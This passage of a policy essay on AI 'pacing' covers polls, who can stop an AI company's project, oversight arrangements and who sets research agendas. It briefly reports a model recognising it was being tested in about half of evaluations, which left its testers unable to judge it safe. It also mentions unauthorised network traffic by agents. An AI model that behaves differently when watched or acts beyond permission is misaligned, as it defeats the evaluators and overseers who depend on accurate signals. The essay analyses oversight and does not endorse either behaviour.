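- The Brussels Times cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which roughly two-thirds oppose the construction of data centres.
- In the poll released with the 2025 statement, about two in three opposed creating superintelligence before it is proven safe and controllable.

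These majorities need not be the same people, so they can't be combined to show that a large majority supports slowing AI. Any two must share at least a third of the population, but all three need not have anyone in common, since each could leave out a different third. Some people surely belong to all three, but the headline figures can't show how many.

The wording of the questions matters too. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want it out of her child's school and have no opinion about how companies do research. The question about superintelligence includes a condition, so people who would be happy to see it built safely can agree. Someone might oppose data centres because of her electricity bill. Local opposition to data centres has already had more effect than any pacing proposal. It blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according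 to The Brussels Times.

A more useful poll would describe one measure and its main drawback. Pollsters might ask whether the government should make companies wait three months before using a new model to build the next one, if that meant hospitals got better models several months later. 80,000 Hours argues that voters need to understand the options because the eventual rules will depend on what they ask for. Current polls show general unease, so a legislator can claim voters' support for almost any measure.

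### Who could stop a company

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that companies build AI and decide when to use it, independent evaluators can examine it and issue warnings, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. They therefore distinguish technical control, where someone could monitor or switch off a system, from institutional control, where a particular person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A rule that a model must never resist shutdown, such as Anthropic's, does not specify who would shut it down.

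They ask every company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a project, and who is accountable for letting it continue? Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under observation. For example, a company might report that its head of training has had the power to stop any run since March, that colleagues challenged 12 of her 40 decisions and changed three, and that she tested the stop in June. If nobody has tested the stop, the company should say so.

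The second question is the hardest for companies today. 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested in about half of cases. OpenAI released it anyway, and the testers had no power to delay the release.

The next table applies the second question to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who would check | Who could make a company stop or wait |
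|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside auditors and board committees | Only the company itself |
| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators | A government agency |
| OpenAI's November post | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project's risk limit | Several outside assessors | The government, when their average estimate is too high |
| MIRI's draft treaty | American and Chinese inspectors | Either country, by refusing to approve a training run |

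Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with the least demanding step, in which a company publishes who holds each power and how long building and checking take. A company can do this alone and without slowing down. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop a project, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. They looked at 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to stock-exchange halts, and found that almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But these were all established mechanisms, so the finding shows little about how often small beginnings fail.

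Publication also can't help with a danger that nobody has recognised. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, a named person with the power to stop the agents would have had no reason to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues include the ability to detect a serious problem in their definition of control, but naming someone in a document doesn't provide that ability.

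A named decision-maker might also become too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision rather than the outcome. If the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, the record would protect her even if the outcome was bad. This seems fair for an accident that harms a few people. But after a catastrophe, nobody may be left to read the record, so for the worst risks someone has to be able to stop the project beforehand.

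### Who writes the list

The people who write research agendas also decide what goes on them. Of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, together about three-quarters of the total. Outside the companies, much of the work comes from a small community of researchers who have worried for years about losing control of AI. Sun says that many on the left long distrusted these researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust", which is a concern if several proposals depend on independent evaluators.

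The effect shows in what is left out. None of AI Futures Project's four options is meant to protect a junior accountant's job or lower an electricity bill, and none makes a company pay for the damage its agents do, although *ModelTalk* discusses whether product liability could do this. The Brussels Times complains that Europe and the rest of the world outside the United States and China have no part in the conversation. A legislator who chose only from such a list of options might never consider the measure that would suit her voters best.

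Companies' knowledge of how they do research is a good reason to consult them on a research agenda, but not to let them choose its questions. People who defend letting them choose usually argue that outsiders can't design a research-model lag without that knowledge. Outsiders can also add to an agenda fairly easily. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who include a professor of public health, worded their three questions so that anyone could ask them unchanged of a laboratory in California or a hospital in Manchester. Unions and consumer groups could contribute their own options, and legislators could ask for these before holding hearings on a bill.

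### What a shared word hides

The vagueness of "pacing" helped the July statement attract signatures, and Mowshowitz thinks it also helped that the drafters did not describe the full extent of the danger. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he discusses Dean Ball's reading, in which pacing is temporary and AI would still improve faster than it does today. Someone who signed because she wanted an indefinite ban might be surprised to be in the same campaign as people who read it that way.

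Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues on *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, though he still prefers the word "pace" to "pause". A vague word does less harm while supporters are asking for things that most of them need, such as better ways to verify an agreement. It becomes a problem when a legislature has to write a number into a bill, and people who thought they were allies discover that some want a wait of 14 days and others want nine months.

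Research agendas can help people start arguing sooner over which measures to support, but long agendas can also delay that argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues think debates stall when people try to settle many details before taking a first step, and nobody will answer 400 questions before the next Congress votes. A legislator could instead start by asking each group that supports pacing to name one measure it would vote against and the evidence that would change its mind.
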